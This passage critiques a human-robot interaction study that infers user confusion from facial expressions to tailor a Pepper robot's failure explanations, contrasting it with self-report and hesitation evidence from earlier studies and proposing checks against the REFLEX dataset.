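People labelled "not confused" had higher confusion scores during the explanation than people labelled "confused". Naoum and colleagues see this as a sign of productive confusion, which the person then resolves. That may be right, but random variation could produce the same pattern under the labelling rule. A score that happens to be high during the explanation will probably be lower a few seconds later, which counts as recovery, while one that happens to be low will probably rise, which counts as confusion. The researchers set the 0.05 threshold above the software's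 normal fluctuations to avoid this problem, but they give no figures showing how well it worked.

The bigger problem is that the method doesn't take into account what the person believes. If the Pepper robot used it with Ben, who is wrong but looks calm, the method would probably predict that he can manage with less detail, and the robot would tell him even less next time. Carla might still be frowning at the half-covered remote when the robot asks for help. If she did, she would get a fuller explanation even though she is close to working out the cause.

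### Is a face more reliable than an answer?

Naoum and colleagues chose to study people's faces because of the small pilot study by Li and colleagues. In that pilot, measurements of participants' faces, heads and eyes distinguished confusing problems from plain ones, but participants' overall confusion ratings did not.

This was weak evidence for preferring facial measurements over ratings. Li and colleagues used the number of people as the sample size when they tested the ratings, but their tests of the video measurements counted hundreds of frames as separate observations, which can make a trivial difference look significant.

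A larger follow-up study found nearly the opposite. In *Invoking and identifying task-oriented interlocutor confusion in human-robot interaction* (Li and Ross, 2023), 81 people solved word problems with a Pepper robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Each person got four plain problems and then four confusing ones, which were too complex, left out information, contained a contradiction or came with false feedback. People rated their confusion from 1 to 5 after each problem, and the median was 1 for the plain problems and 4 for the confusing ones. In one of the two groups, the robot then offered help, and the median fell to 3.

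People's facial expressions were much less informative. Software sorted them into seven basic emotions, and the association between emotion and type of problem was between 0.05 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pitch of people's voices did not differ detectably. In the pilot, people turned or tilted their heads less when they were confused, but in the follow-up they did so slightly more.

Hesitation was a better signal of confusion. People stayed silent about 0.8 standard deviations longer before answering the confusing problems, according to the reported averages. A robot could measure such pauses with a microphone, though people also pause over questions that are merely hard.

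Naoum and colleagues cite the follow-up study, but not its finding about self-report. Their software may work better than the follow-up study's because it scores confusion directly, while the other had no category for confusion. Still, the reason they gave for not asking people largely no longer applied by the time they did their research.

The follow-up study doesn't show that people can tell when they have misunderstood something. The difficulty of its problems was hard to miss, and people usually know when they can't answer a question. Participants also always saw the confusing problems last, after rating several plain ones, which may have made the contrast more obvious. Self-report therefore seems a reasonable way to find people who feel stuck, but it misses people who are confidently wrong.

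### Checking faces against results

Researchers could test the face-based labels without running another experiment. *REFLEX Dataset* (Khanna, Naoum and colleagues, 2025) provides the data from the shelf task, including whether each person resolved each failure and how understandable they found the explanations in each round. The most useful figure would be the share of unresolved failures in which the rule labelled the person "not confused".

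Judging by the published totals, this share may be large. In the first round, at least 22 of the 55 people failed to put the pen box where it belonged. The rule labelled 20% to 40% of people as confused when the robot could not place or carry an object, which is at most 22 people for each type of failure. Even if everyone it labelled had misplaced the box, it could have found all the people who did so only at the top of that range. The totals also don't show whether the people it labelled were the ones who misplaced the box.

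Someone could choose the right shelf by luck, so a correct placement would not prove that they understood the failure. The robot could check by asking a short question with a known answer, such as "Why couldn't I put the box there?" This would take a few seconds, and a wrong answer would reveal someone like Ben, which a rating or a frown would not.
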